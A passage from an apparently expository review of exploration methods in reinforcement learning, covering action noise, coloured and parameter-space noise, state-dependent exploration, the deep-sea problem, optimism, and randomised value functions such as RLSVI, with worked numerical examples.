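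Hollenstein and colleagues point out that SAC's entropy target normally stays fixed throughout training, so the agent must remain equally random on average even after it has found the best policy, which often has no randomness. They also found that papers on DDPG and TD3 did not mention reducing the noise over time, and that most software libraries offered no way to do it. In their experiments on six simulated tasks, gradually reducing the noise generally improved the learned policy and made results more consistent between runs. No single noise scale worked best on every task. The agent could learn some tasks only with a particular kind or amount of noise, and on others certain noise settings prevented learning.

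### Dithering with a short list of actions

Some agents choose from a short list, such as steering left, straight or right, and have no mean action to perturb. An agent that estimates the value Q(s, a) of each action can use ε-greedy selection instead. (This ε is a fixed probability, not the random number in the Gaussian policy.) With k actions, the agent chooses as follows:

π(a | s) = 1 − ε + ε/k for the action with the highest Q, and ε/k for every other action.

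*Boltzmann selection* makes the probabilities depend on the estimated values:

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/τ) / Σ_b exp(Q(s, b)/τ),

where the sum runs over all the actions b. The temperature τ controls the randomness. A high temperature makes all actions almost equally likely, and a temperature near zero makes the agent almost always take the action with the highest estimate.

Suppose the robot's estimates are 1.0 for going straight, 0.9 for steering towards the wall and −1.0 for steering towards the drop. With ε = 0.1, it goes straight about 93 per cent of the time and steers each way about 3 per cent of the time. With Boltzmann selection at τ = 0.5, the figures are 54 per cent for straight, 45 per cent for the wall and 1 per cent for the drop. Boltzmann selection rarely tries the action that looks bad, while ε-greedy tries it as often as the one that looks nearly best.

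*Perturbation-based exploration methods in deep reinforcement learning* (2020) classes both rules as noise in the space of actions. Policy gradient methods also use the Boltzmann formula, usually called a *softmax policy*, with scores from the policy network in place of Q. Papini and colleagues show that the temperature then has much the same role as σ in a Gaussian policy. Language models choose their next word with a rule of the same form.

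Unlike the other two rules, Gaussian noise favours actions close to the mean. A random choice under ε-greedy can be any action on the list, however extreme. All three rules are still forms of dithering. The robot would try steering towards the wall no more often if its estimate of 0.9 came from a single trial than if it came from a thousand.

### How noise smooths the objective

A policy gradient method with noise doesn't climb the reward function itself. It climbs an average of that function over the actions near μ, and averaging can remove bumps that would otherwise trap it. Suppose joints between the stones add a ripple to the reward from the earlier example:

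R(a) = −(a − 1)² + 0.3 cos(10(a − 1)).

A robot that followed the exact slope of this function from a = 0 would stop at about a = 0.41, on top of a small bump. With Gaussian noise, the expected reward is

J(μ) = −(μ − 1)² − σ² + 0.3 e^(−50σ²) cos(10(μ − 1)).

At σ = 0.05 the ripple keeps 88 per cent of its height, and the robot still gets stuck. At σ = 0.5 the ripple keeps less than 0.001 per cent of its height, so the only peak is at μ = 1 and the robot can climb all the way to it.

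Wang and colleagues show that the same smoothing occurs in a single state for any Gaussian policy, if the values of the actions stay fixed. As σ² increases, the smoothed objective evens out as temperatures do in a heated object over time, with fine detail disappearing first. This matters most for chaotic systems, in which tiny changes to the policy produce large changes in the return. The objective can then be so jagged that it has no gradient, but its smoothed version still has one.

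They tested this on a hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that had to learn to stand, with five training runs at each of four noise scales σ. Training succeeded at σ = 0.05 and σ = 0.5. It failed at σ = 0.005 because the objective remained too jagged, and at σ = 5 because the smoothing removed the solution as well as the jaggedness.

Smoothing can also erase the best policy when its peak is narrow. Wang and colleagues trained a simulated quadrotor to balance, which requires almost exactly equal thrust on both sides. They started from the optimal policy, but the return dropped after the first round of updates and never recovered. The ledge could cause the same problem if the fastest line ran close to the drop. Noise would make that line a poor choice on average, so the robot would learn to drive further from the edge than it would need to without noise.

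Designers might try to get the best of both by starting with a lot of noise and reducing it. In *Reimagining Exploration*, Bolland (2025) interprets policy gradient methods in roughly this way, as *optimisation by continuation*, which means solving a series of simplified versions of a problem on the way to the original. Bolland argues that the variance should depend on how learning has gone so far, to avoid local optima. Wang and colleagues are more sceptical about reducing the noise all the way to zero. They compare this to running the spread of heat backwards, a problem in which a tiny error at the start can lead to a completely different answer. Their warning applies to jagged objectives in particular. If the underlying objective is smooth, its gradient remains well behaved as the noise disappears.

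### Training with noise and deploying without it

The noise is no longer needed after training, so engineers commonly switch it off by setting a = μ(s). Random actions are also hard to reconcile with the reliability, safety and traceability standards for vehicles and industrial plants. But training optimised the policy with noise, and the best mean action under noise may not be the best without it.

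Montenegro, Mussi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients*, limit the difference. Let L measure how sharply the return can change when the actions change, and let d be the number of action components. Adding noise to any policy, or removing it, then changes the expected return by at most L√d σ. Now take the best noise-free policy. Adding noise to it costs at most L√d σ. The best policy with noise does at least as well as that, and switching its noise off costs at most another L√d σ. So

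return lost by training with noise ≤ 2L√d σ.

They also construct a problem in which the loss is at least 0.28 L√d σ, so no analysis could remove the dependence on σ. The loss can also be zero, as in the first steering example, where the noise lowers the whole reward curve by σ² without moving its peak. The robot therefore learns μ = 1 and recovers the full reward when the noise stops.

A smaller σ reduces this possible loss but requires more training data. Under certain smoothness assumptions, halving the permitted error multiplies Montenegro and colleagues' upper bound on the number of samples by 8 if the goal is the best policy at a fixed noise scale. If the goal is the best noise-free policy, σ must shrink with the permitted error, and the bound is multiplied by 32. The proofs require σ to stay fixed during training, and the known guarantees don't hold if the algorithm learns it.

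Experiments with three simulated robots tested noise variances from 0.01 to 100. The gap between the return with noise and the return without it widened as the variance increased. When the noise was added to the actions, the policies that performed best without noise were those trained at a variance of 1 for the swimming robot and 10 for the hopping and running robots, well above the smallest variance tested.

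If the task has a safety constraint, designers have to check the cost as well as the return after they switch the noise off. *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) measures how both change at five noise levels.

### How common dithering is, and why

In 2017, Osband and colleagues called dithering the most widely used exploration method, and later sources broadly agree, at least for continuous control. *Policy Search in Continuous Action Domains* (2018) reports that all but a few of the algorithms it covers add noise to the actions, while the exceptions add it to the policy's parameters. Ciosek and Whiteson wrote that most applications of deterministic policy gradients simply used independent Gaussian or Ornstein–Uhlenbeck noise. In 2019, Papini and colleagues called perturbing actions the most used approach for continuous problems,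 and in 2022 Hollenstein and colleagues called it the most widely used baseline.

*Scalable Exploration for High-Dimensional Continuous Control via Value-Guided Flow* (2026) still describes the Gaussian as a common choice for policies and noise. In *Exploration in Continuous Control RL* (June 2026), Raffin lists independent action noise as the default in simulation but warns that it makes real robots shake dangerously. In *Fade to... Red?* (November 2026), López and Cruz call perturbing actions with noise the "simplest and most widely used strategy" in continuous control.

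None of these researchers counted how often people use each method, and several were proposing an alternative, which gave them a reason to describe dithering as the standard method. Better evidence comes from how the algorithms work. REINFORCE and PPO need a random policy to estimate their gradients, so they dither by default and usually keep sampling random actions even when someone adds another form of exploration. DDPG, TD3 and SAC include noise in their standard design. Some of the proposed replacements also dither in the broad sense. For example, López and Cruz recommend noise that changes slowly from step to step but still ignores what the agent is uncertain about. The claim is therefore well supported for policy gradient methods, though the evidence does not show how large a majority of them dither.

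Dithering is popular because it takes only a line or two of code and doesn't require an estimate of what the agent doesn't know, which is hard to get from a large neural network. The gradient formula requires the probability of each action, which is simple to calculate for a Gaussian policy. Wasted trials also do little harm in a simulator.

Dithering is also often good enough. When Hollenstein and colleagues increased the noise, their agents generally visited a wider range of states, but in most tasks this did not help them learn. Many standard tasks reward small improvements immediately, so an agent can learn from actions close to those it already takes.

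The analysis in *Value-Guided Flow* found that Gaussian noise produced useful actions when actions had up to about 10 components but became less and less informative beyond that. One probable reason is that independent perturbations cancel out. If 100 artificial muscles pull on the same joint and each receives independent noise, the average pull varies only a tenth as much as a single muscle's pull, so the joint hardly moves from where the mean action would put it.

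## Noise that persists over time or acts on the policy's parameters

Independent perturbations cancel out over time as well as across the parts of a body. Consider a very simple robot whose position x changes by exactly the action it takes:

x_{t+1} = x_t + a_t.

A robot whose mean action is 0 is moved only by noise, here with σ = 0.1 at each step. After 100 steps, its position is the sum of 100 perturbations. If they are independent, their variances add up to 100 × 0.1² = 1, so the final position has a standard deviation of 1. If the robot instead draws one perturbation at the start and repeats it at every step, the final position is 100 times that perturbation and has a standard deviation of 10, even though the noise at each step has the same standard deviation in both cases.

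If perturbations with standard deviation σ add up over T steps, independent noise spreads the final position by σ√T and a constant offset spreads it by σT, so the gap widens in longer episodes. Noise can also fall between these extremes. If each perturbation has a correlation of 0.9 with the previous one, the spread after 100 steps is about four times that of independent noise.

A trained policy usually corrects its course, which reduces all these figures. If the mean action moves the robot a tenth of the way back to its starting line at each step, the spread settles at about 0.23 with independent noise and at 1 with a constant offset.

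### Why independent noise shakes real robots

The ledge robot picks a steering angle ten times a second. With independent noise of σ = 2 degrees, the difference between successive perturbations has a standard deviation of 2.8 degrees, and half the time the two perturbations point in opposite directions. Rückstieß, Sehnke and colleagues (2010), in *Exploring Parameter Space in Reinforcement Learning*, warned that a robot might be unable to carry out such commands, or might break trying. Raffin, Kober and Stulp (2020), in *Smooth Exploration for Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, trained a robot whose flexible neck is moved by four tendons. They had to stop training with independent noise early because the rapid changes in force were wearing the tendons against their bearings and would have snapped them.

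Much of this noise never shows up in the robot's motion. Motors and limbs have inertia, so they respond to something like a running average of recent commands. Engineers call this a low-pass filter, because slow changes get through and fast ones mostly don't. Suppose the wheels' actual angle y moves a tenth of the way towards the commanded angle at each step:

y_{t+1} = 0.9 y_t + 0.1 a_t.

Independent noise of 2 degrees then turns the wheels by only about 0.5 degrees, while a constant offset of 2 degrees eventually turns them by the full 2 degrees. The robot wears out its steering and still explores very little. The faster it sends commands, the more the noise in them cancels out before the wheels can respond. Designers could raise σ to compensate, but that would increase the wear.

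### Ornstein–Uhlenbeck and coloured noise

The Ornstein–Uhlenbeck noise in the original DDPG makes each perturbation depend on the last:

ε_t = ε_{t−1} − κ ε_{t−1} Δt + σ √Δt ξ_t.

Here ξ_t is drawn from a standard normal distribution at each step, κ sets how strongly the noise returns to zero, and Δt is the length of a time step. Hollenstein and colleagues used the values from a popular software library, κ = 0.15 and Δt = 0.01. Each perturbation then keeps 99.85 per cent of the previous one, and would take about 460 steps to halve without new noise. With these values, the standard deviation of the noise settles at about 1.8σ in the long run, rather than σ.

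*Coloured noise* controls persistence with a single number, β. Any sequence of perturbations is a mixture of slow and fast waves, and in coloured noise the power at frequency f is proportional to

1 / f^β.

With β = 0 all frequencies are equally strong, which gives independent or *white* noise. Slow waves increasingly dominate in *pink* noise (β = 1) and *red* noise (β = 2). To generate the noise, a program draws random coefficients for all the frequencies, multiplies each by f^(−β/2), converts the result into a sequence over time and rescales it to a variance of 1. Each perturbation on its own still has the usual normal distribution, and β changes only how it relates to its neighbours.

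López and Cruz measured the effect on a simulated robot arm moved by noise alone for 50 steps. The gripper's maximum distance from its starting point averaged 24.5 centimetres with white noise, 47.0 with pink and 61.4 with red. The jerkiness of the commands fell by a factor of about 19 from white to red.

Noise can be too persistent, since a robot that keeps moving in one direction eventually hits something. In *Infant Spontaneous Movement Noise Improves Exploration in Deep RL*, López, Ernst and colleagues (2026) simulated random paths in a square area. White noise kept the paths near the centre, and red noise often left them stuck at the edges. Noise with β between 0.5 and 1 gave a better balance, though a smaller square would have favoured white noise and a larger one red noise.

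The colour of the noise can also change which policy is best while the noise is applied. In the example at the start of this section, the average final position is 0 under both kinds of noise, but the average squared distance from the start is 1 with independent noise and 100 with a constant offset. *Pink Noise LQR* derives a similar result for linear systems with quadratic costs: the noise colour does not affect the expected trajectory of a given linear policy, but it changes the expected cost and therefore which policy is optimal.

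### State-dependent exploration

Coloured noise can still push the robot left at one moment and right at another when it is in exactly the same state. *State-dependent exploration* (SDE) removes this inconsistency by making the perturbation a function of the state:

a_t = μ(s_t; θ) + ε(s_t; θ_ε), with θ_ε drawn from N(0, σ²) once per episode.

Here θ stands for the policy's parameters and θ_ε for those of the exploration function. Within an episode, the same state always gets the same perturbation.

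Suppose the ledge robot steers back towards its intended line by 20 degrees for every metre it has strayed, and the exploration function adds 6 degrees per metre for this drive. Whenever the robot is 20 centimetres off the line, it steers 5.2 degrees instead of 4. In this linear case, SDE is the same as changing the policy's own parameter from 20 to 26, so the robot is in effect trying out a slightly more aggressive way of driving.

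Because θ_ε is normally distributed, a linear exploration function also gives a normally distributed action in each state. The action's standard deviation is easy to calculate, so REINFORCE and similar algorithms can use SDE and learn the scale of the noise. In the example, however, the perturbation is zero when the robot is exactly on its line and grows with the distance from the line, whether or not that is useful.

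In *gSDE*, Raffin and colleagues' generalised version, the exploration function takes as input the features from the policy network's last hidden layer instead of the raw state, and the agent redraws θ_ε every n steps instead of only once per episode. Designers can set n anywhere from 1, which makes the noise independent from step to step, to the episode length, which makes it persist throughout the episode.

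On the tendon-driven neck, two hours of training with gSDE produced a policy about as accurate as one trained with independent noise and a filter that smoothed the commands. Its movements were much less jittery, with an average change between steps of 0.20 degrees, compared with 0.38 for the other policy. Raffin and colleagues also used gSDE to train a four-legged robot to walk and a small car to drive around a track, both without a simulator.

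### Parameter noise

Instead of adding anything to the action, the agent can perturb the policy network itself:

a_t = μ(s_t; θ + ε), with ε drawn from N(0, σ²I) once per episode.

The symbol I means that every parameter receives independent noise of the same size. For the whole episode the agent follows a slightly different policy, which responds consistently to each state. Rückstieß and colleagues describe a policy gradient method that learns directly from such trials. If m_i is the average value of parameter i and θ_i is the value drawn for this episode, the method multiplies the episode's return by

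(θ_i − m_i) / σ_i².

This has the same form as the score of a Gaussian policy, but each parameter is drawn once per episode rather than at every step. The return therefore contains less noise from other random choices, which makes it easier to tell which change helped.

The drawback of parameter noise is that a network can have millions of parameters. In *Contrasting Exploration in Parameter and Action Space*, Vemula, Sun and Bagnell (2019) derived upper bounds on the number of trials needed to get close to a point where the gradient is zero. For parameter noise, the bound grows with the square of the number of parameters and does not depend on the episode's length. For action noise, it grows with the square of the number of action components and the fourth power of the episode's length. The analysis assumes that total cost stays bounded however long the episode is, and covers methods that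 search the parameters without differentiating the policy.

Plappert, Houthooft and colleagues (2017), in *Parameter Space Noise for Exploration*, avoided part of this problem by using parameter noise only to collect data and still computing gradients through the network in the usual way. Nobody knows in advance how much a given σ will change the robot's behaviour, so their method measures the distance between the actions of the perturbed and unperturbed policies. If the distance is below a target, the method multiplies σ by a constant slightly above 1; otherwise it divides σ by that constant.

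### Comparisons up to 2023

In early experiments, agents learned better when the noise persisted. On a simulated pole-balancing task, Rückstieß and colleagues varied how often REINFORCE drew a new perturbation, from every step to one step in eight on average. It learned faster with less frequent changes, although going from one step in four to one in eight made almost no difference. On a simulated ball-catching task, REINFORCE with SDE learned to catch the ball in all 100 runs, while the ordinary version usually failed.

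Plappert and colleagues tested parameter noise on 21 Atari games with DQN, an algorithm that estimates the value of each action. Parameter noise often beat ε-greedy exploration, especially in games that reward consistent behaviour, and otherwise did about as well. They also tested it with DDPG on simulated robots. With other kinds of noise, a running robot called HalfCheetah wriggled forward on its back, while parameter noise helped it find a better way to move. On most of the other standard tasks, the type of noise mattered little, and DDPG learned good policies even without noise.

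The differences were larger when rewards were rare. On two of five such tasks (swinging up a pole and driving a weak car out of a valley), DDPG succeeded with parameter noise but never found any reward with the other kinds, including Ornstein–Uhlenbeck noise. Every version failed on the hardest of the five.

Raffin and colleagues compared return with smoothness on four simulated walking and running tasks, using SAC and ten runs of a million steps per setting. Their continuity cost is 100 times the average squared change between successive actions, with each change expressed as a fraction of the largest possible change. The cost is 0 for a constant action and 100 for an action that jumps between its limits at every step. The table gives the average return followed by the continuity cost during training.

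| Exploration | HalfCheetah | Ant | Hopper | Walker2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 2562 / 2.6 | 2600 / 2.0 | 1661 / 1.8 | 2216 / 1.8 |
| Independent noise | 2994 / 4.8 | 3394 / 5.1 | 2434 / 3.6 | 2225 / 3.6 |
| Ornstein–Uhlenbeck | 2692 / 2.9 | 2849 / 2.3 | 2200 / 2.1 | 2089 / 2.0 |
| Parameter noise | 2834 / 2.9 | 3294 / 2.1 | 1685 / 2.2 | 2294 / 1.8 |
| gSDE, redrawn every 8 steps | 2850 / 4.1 | 3459 / 3.9 | 2646 / 2.4 | 2341 / 2.5 |

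Ornstein–Uhlenbeck noise was smoother than independent noise but earned less reward on every task. gSDE was also smoother on all four tasks and earned more reward than independent noise on three, although on Ant and Hopper the gain was about the size of the statistical error. Parameter noise did badly on Hopper, which makes it hard to accept the claim in *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning* (2026) that it has "consistently matched or outperformed" action noise on continuous control.

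Hollenstein and colleagues ran 14,400 experiments in 2022, with four algorithms, six tasks and 20 runs per setting. Overall, they found no significant difference between the policies learned with Gaussian and with Ornstein–Uhlenbeck noise. Ornstein–Uhlenbeck noise was better on two tasks and Gaussian noise on one, with no difference on the other three. Ornstein–Uhlenbeck noise also covered more states on every task except Hopper, where a wrong move can end the episode early. A larger noise scale tended to improve results on a task where a car in a valley has to rock back and forth to build up speed, but to make them much worse on Hopper.

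A year later, Eberhard, Hollenstein and colleagues tested other colours of noise with SAC and a similar algorithm, MPO (*Pink Noise Is All You Need*, 2023). Pink noise significantly outperformed both white and Ornstein–Uhlenbeck noise across a wide range of tasks, and they recommended it as the default. *Colored Noise in PPO* (2023) extended the idea to PPO.

### What later work has found

Two studies from 2026 weaken the case for a single default colour. In June, López and colleagues compared seven kinds of noise on 12 tasks with TD3 and SAC. Averaged over all tasks and both algorithms, noise with β between 0.5 and 1 scored higher than white noise, and red and Ornstein–Uhlenbeck noise scored lowest. But with TD3 alone, none of the constant colours in that range beat white noise. When they paired runs that shared a random seed, only one kind of noise beat white noise in significantly more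 than half of the pairs. Its β rose from 0.7 to 0.9 during training, a pattern they took from videos of babies' movements, and it won 56 per cent of the pairs. Since they tested several kinds, one narrow win is weak evidence for that schedule.

In November, López and Cruz reported 6,000 training runs with SAC on four simulated tasks for a robot arm or hand. They tried 49 schedules that kept β constant or changed it steadily. Most of the coloured schedules learned faster than white noise on average, but most of that gain came from the easiest task, moving the gripper to a target. On a task that required picking up a block, 15 of the 48 coloured schedules learned significantly more slowly, possibly because persistent noise holds the gripper open or shut for too long. None of the 48 reached a significantly higher success rate by the end of training.

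The effect on smoothness was much clearer. Pink noise cut the jerkiness of the commands to 53 per cent of its level under white noise, and red noise cut it to 32 per cent. López and Cruz therefore recommend red noise for robots, contrary to Eberhard and colleagues' advice. López and Cruz suggest that the disagreement is partly due to their short episodes, which lasted 50 or 100 steps, whereas standard control tasks can last 1,000. gSDE cut jerkiness to 44 per cent, but agents using it learned worst of all. However, López and Cruz redrew its noise only once per episode, and Raffin and colleagues had mostly got higher returns by redrawing it every 8 steps.

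For now, the evidence that persistent noise makes exploration smoother is much stronger than the evidence that it produces better policies. López and Cruz calculated jerkiness from the commands in a simulator, so they did not measure wear on a real machine, for which the best evidence is still the damaged tendons.

Researchers have also begun to use parameter noise with language models. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Explore with Parameter-Space Noise*, perturbed a model's parameters before it answered mathematics problems and kept the perturbation fixed until the answers were complete. After training, the model was more likely to solve a problem at least once in many attempts.

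### Consistent noise is not directed exploration

All these methods make exploration more consistent, but persistent noise is still dithering in the broad sense, because none of the standard versions directs exploration towards what the agent does not know. An offset that lasts a whole drive might carry the ledge robot onto the smooth stone, but it is just as likely to push the robot towards the wall. Plappert and colleagues' rule for σ doesn't change this, because it responds to how much the actions change, not to how much data the agent has.

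Parameter noise can look like deep exploration, in which an agent chooses actions for what they let it learn later. Plappert and colleagues tested parameter noise on a chain of states with a tiny reward near the start and a large one at the far end. It solved chains on which ε-greedy exploration failed, and outperformed bootstrapped DQN, a method designed for deep exploration. But the best policy was to go right in every state, so a single lucky perturbation could produce it. They expected parameter noise to do worse if the right action varied from state to state. Parameter noise also failed on the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, which is very hard to explore.

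Parameter noise would come closer to deep exploration if its size reflected epistemic uncertainty, which more data would reduce. Bai and colleagues point to theoretical work that treats parameter noise as approximate *posterior sampling*, in which the agent draws one hypothesis that fits its data and acts on it for a whole episode. This requires noise that is large where the data leave many possibilities open and that shrinks as they are ruled out, but noise with the same σ for every parameter meets neither requirement. Raffin accordingly lists exploration scaled by uncertainty separately from correlated noise.

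## Why dithering fails on distant rewards, and when it is enough

In Plappert and colleagues' chain of states, the same action was right everywhere, so one lucky perturbation could produce the whole route. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions*, by Osband and colleagues, compares ways of exploring on a problem without this shortcut.

### The deep-sea problem

A diver starts in the top left cell of a grid with N rows and N columns. At every step the diver sinks one row and moves one column left or right, so a dive lasts N steps. At the left edge, a move left goes straight down. A chest lies in the bottom right cell. To open it, the diver has to choose right at all N steps, because a single move left puts the chest out of reach for that dive.

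Each move right along this diagonal gives a reward of −0.01/N, and each move left gives 0. The chest holds either treasure, with a reward of 1, or a bomb, with a reward of −1. Both are equally likely, and the contents stay the same in every episode. If the chest holds treasure, the best policy always goes right and earns 1 − N × 0.01/N = 0.99. If it holds a bomb, the best policy goes left and earns 0.

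The agent knows all this except what is in the chest and which of its two actions moves it right in each cell. The action that moves it right varies from cell to cell, but the agent can identify it by trying either action once in that cell.

An agent that picks actions at random opens the chest with probability (1/2)^N per dive, so it needs 2^N dives on average. That is 1,024 dives for N = 10 and about 10^15 for N = 50. At one dive a second, N = 50 would take about 36 million years, even though the grid has only 2,500 cells.

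Dithering usually does worse than this, because it adds noise to a policy that already favours going left. The agent's best guess is that the chest is worth nothing, since treasure and bomb cancel out, while getting there carries a known penalty. With ε-greedy exploration at ε = 0.1, an agent that has learned what the actions mean goes right only 5 per cent of the time. For N = 10, it opens the chest in about one dive in 10 trillion.

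### Two criticisms of dithering

Osband and colleagues make two objections to dithering. One is that a dithering agent never stops trying an action, however much evidence it has that the action is bad. This is wasteful even in one-step (bandit) problems. With three steering choices and ε = 0.1, the ledge robot may be certain after ten thousand trials that steering towards the drop is a mistake, but it will still do so in one step out of thirty, or about once every three seconds.

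The other objection is that a dithering agent doesn't plan ahead in order to learn. Going right in the first cell of the deep-sea grid teaches the agent nothing once it knows what each action does there. The move matters because it leads to a second cell, from which the agent can reach a third, and so on to the chest, but a dithering agent doesn't consider this when it chooses an action.

Myopic exploration, which values only immediate information and reward, fixes only the first fault. In the first cell, a myopic agent experiments until it knows which action is which. After that, going right carries a penalty and no immediate benefit, so the agent stops doing it and probably never reaches the chest. On this problem, myopic exploration is therefore worse than dithering, which would eventually reach the chest.

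### Optimism

An optimistic agent assumes the best outcome its data still allow, so in the deep-sea problem it assumes the chest holds treasure until it has looked. Going right is the only way to get the treasure, so the agent goes right wherever it knows how and guesses where it doesn't.

Suppose the agent's first guess is wrong and it drifts left. That dive fails, but the agent now knows how to go right from the first cell. On the next dive it does so and guesses in the second cell. Every dive takes it at least one cell further along the diagonal, so it opens the chest within about N dives. For N = 50, it takes about 26 dives on average. The exploration is deep because the agent accepts a small loss on every step to learn something it can learn only at the end.

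This agent knew where the chest was. R-max, the optimistic algorithm that assumes the maximum reward wherever it lacks data, works without that knowledge. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, prove a guarantee for a version of R-max in worlds without randomness. In each episode the agent follows the plan that looks best under its optimistic assumptions. If the plan earns what the agent expected, the plan is optimal. If it earns less, the agent must have tried some action in some state for the first time, because its model was already correct for everything it had tried before. With S states and A actions, this can happen at most S × A times. The deep-sea grid with N = 50 has 2,500 cells and two actions, so 5,000 dives are always enough.

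Optimism does not protect the agent. An optimistic agent opens the chest whether or not there is a bomb inside, and it survives only because this bomb deducts a point and isn't fatal. R-max is also difficult to use in practice because it needs a table of every state. Osband and colleagues consider it an open challenge to design optimistic algorithms that remain computable when there are too many states to list.

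### Randomised value functions

Their alternative is based on posterior sampling, also called Thompson sampling. The agent draws one hypothesis at random, favoring likelier ones, and acts on it for a whole episode instead of always assuming the best. In the deep-sea problem, the chest holds treasure in half the drawn hypotheses. On those dives the agent behaves like the optimist, so it needs about twice as many dives as the optimist.

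| Way of exploring | Expected dives to find the best policy | For N = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| None (always act on the best guess) | probably never | – |
| Myopic | probably never | – |
| Uniformly random actions | 2^N | about 10^15 |
| Optimism | at most about N | 50 |
| Random draws of a hypothesis | at most about 2N | 100 |

Drawing an exact hypothesis about a large world is usually impossible. RLSVI, the randomised version of least-squares value iteration, approximates it with ordinary curve fitting. Before each episode, the algorithm does the following:

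1. It takes all the transitions recorded so far, each consisting of a state, an action, a reward r and the next state s′, and adds to every reward a random number z with mean 0 and variance v.
2. It draws a random starting guess for the value function, to which the fit will stay close wherever there are few data.
3. It fits the values backwards from the end of the episode, so that Q(s, a) comes as near as possible to r + z + max Q(s′, a′) over the recorded transitions.
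4. It takes the action with the highest fitted value at every step of the next episode, with no further noise.

Fitting perturbed data in this way is equivalent to sampling from the Bayesian posterior for a linear model with Gaussian noise, but is only an approximation for sequences of decisions.

The noise depends on how much the agent knows. If the agent keeps a separate value for each state and action, and has tried a given pair n times, the noise in that pair's value has variance

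v / (n + v/λ),

where λ is the variance of the random starting guess. With v = λ = 1, the standard deviation is 1 for an action the agent has never tried, 0.5 after three trials and 0.1 after ninety-nine. The agent therefore stops experimenting with actions it has good reason to reject, which answers the first criticism.

Step 3 answers the second. Suppose the agent knows everything well except one action in a distant state. In some episodes the noise makes that action look excellent. Each state's value includes the value of the next state, so the states leading there look better too, and the agent heads for the distant state. This works only if the algorithm uses the same random numbers z throughout the backward calculation. If it drew new ones for each step, optimistic and pessimistic errors would tend to cancel. The agent must also keep the same value function for the whole episode. If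 it drew a new one at every step, it would keep changing its plan and would not explore deeply.

### What RLSVI guarantees and what it achieved

*Regret* is the return an agent loses during learning compared with acting optimally from the start. Osband and colleagues prove that, apart from logarithmic factors, RLSVI's expected regret over L episodes grows no faster than

H² √(X · A · L),

where H is the length of an episode, X is the number of states possible at each step and A is the number of actions. The average regret per episode falls in proportion to 1/√L. To bring it below a chosen level, the agent needs a number of episodes that grows only in proportion to X, which is too few to learn all the transition probabilities accurately. The proof covers agents that store a separate value for each state and action, and it averages over a random distribution of problems, so it promises nothing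 about the worst one. It doesn't extend to neural networks.

In experiments on deep-sea grids with N = 10, RLSVI had less regret than UCRL2, an established optimistic algorithm, but more than PSRL, which samples a complete model of the world. When RLSVI used suitable features to generalise between cells, its learning time grew roughly with the square of N instead of doubling with every extra row. However, if the rewards themselves were noisy and RLSVI added too little noise of its own (v was too small), the agent sometimes settled on a poor policy and never opened the chest.

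Refitting everything before each episode is too slow for large networks. A faster version trains several networks, each on its own perturbed copy of the data, and picks one at random to control each episode. For N = 25, where random actions would need about 34 million dives on average, adding networks beyond about 20 brought little further benefit.

Osband and colleagues also tried a physical task, in which a cart on a rail must swing up a hanging pole and balance it. Each push has a small cost, and the agent earns a reward only while the pole is upright and nearly still with the cart near the middle. DQN with ε-greedy exploration learned to leave the cart motionless, however slowly they reduced ε. An ensemble of 20 networks with the same architecture learned to swing the pole up. This shows that deep exploration can work with neural networks, but it is little evidence of how often engineers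 need it, because Osband and colleagues designed the reward to require it.

### What carries over to policy gradients

RLSVI learns values and has no mean action to perturb. *Generalization and Exploration via Randomized Value Functions*, the earlier paper on RLSVI, describes a chain of states with a reward only at the far end, where dithering leads to exponentially large regret. It remarks that a similar result holds for policy gradient methods.

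REINFORCE estimates the policy gradient by multiplying each episode's return by the score of its actions. If every return is zero, every estimate is zero and the policy doesn't change. When a reward requires 50 correct choices in a row and the policy picks between two actions at random each time, a batch of 10,000 episodes has about one chance in a hundred billion of containing any reward.

Even an exact gradient would hardly help. In the deep-sea problem with N = 50 and treasure in the chest, suppose a policy goes right with probability ½ in every cell. In the slope of the expected return with respect to the probability of going right in the first cell, the treasure contributes 2^−49, or about 2 × 10^−15, and the costs along the diagonal contribute about −0.0004. The contribution from the costs is over 200 billion times as large, so a policy gradient method learns to go left, and it does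 so more reliably when its gradient is more accurate.

The same arithmetic applies to Gaussian noise on a mean action. Suppose the ledge robot would find a faster route only if it steered at least one standard deviation to the right of its mean action for twenty steps in a row. With independent noise, each step has about a 16 per cent chance, and all twenty together have about one chance in 10^16. A perturbation drawn once and held for the whole drive would succeed in about 16 per cent of drives. Persistent noise improves the odds for routes that match its pattern, but a constant offset would never find a route that required the robot to steer right for ten steps and then left for ten.

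*PC-PG* (Agarwal, Henaff and colleagues, 2020) traces the problem to where episodes begin. Policy gradient methods have good guarantees if the starting states are already spread widely over the world. From a single starting state, the number of samples that both they and ε-greedy Q-learning need can grow exponentially with how far ahead the agent must look. Designers usually can't choose where a real robot starts, but in a simulator they could start some dives one cell above the chest, where random actions open it a quarter of the time, and work backwards from there.

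PC-PG therefore lets the agent create its own starting points. It keeps a collection of the policies learned so far, called a *policy cover*. In each round, the agent uses one of these policies to reach some part of the environment, and a policy gradient method trains a new policy from there, with a bonus for reaching states and actions that the cover rarely visits. The new policy joins the cover, so the next round can start from the places it reaches. In the deep-sea grid, one round might produce a policy that reaches the fifth cell on the diagonal, from which the sixth is only one step away. The policy gradient method still chooses actions at random, but it now starts close enough to unfamiliar states for random actions to reach them.

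When a single policy learns from exploration bonuses, the bonus for a region disappears once the agent has seen enough of it, and the policy may then forget how to get there. The collection prevents this by keeping the old policy. Agarwal and colleagues prove that the number of samples PC-PG needs grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, both for environments small enough to list in a table and for a class of larger ones with linear structure. In experiments, PC-PG learned in settings where random network distillation, a popular bonus method, often missed the best policy. The proofs assume a finite list of actions and an agent that can return to the start at any moment, so they do not apply to a robot that steers by continuous angles and might get stuck.

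### The case for dithering: the myopic exploration gap

Dithering would not be the usual choice if it always performed this badly. In *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, Dann, Mansour and colleagues (2022) study which problems it works on. They use "myopic exploration" for ε-greedy, softmax and Gaussian noise, the methods Osband and colleagues call dithering. The term does not cover the information-seeking method that stalls in the first cell of the deep-sea grid.

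Their central observation is that a dithering agent doesn't need to stumble on the best policy. It only needs to stumble on a better one, repeatedly, until no improvement is left. Let π be the policy that the agent currently thinks best. The *myopic exploration gap* of π is

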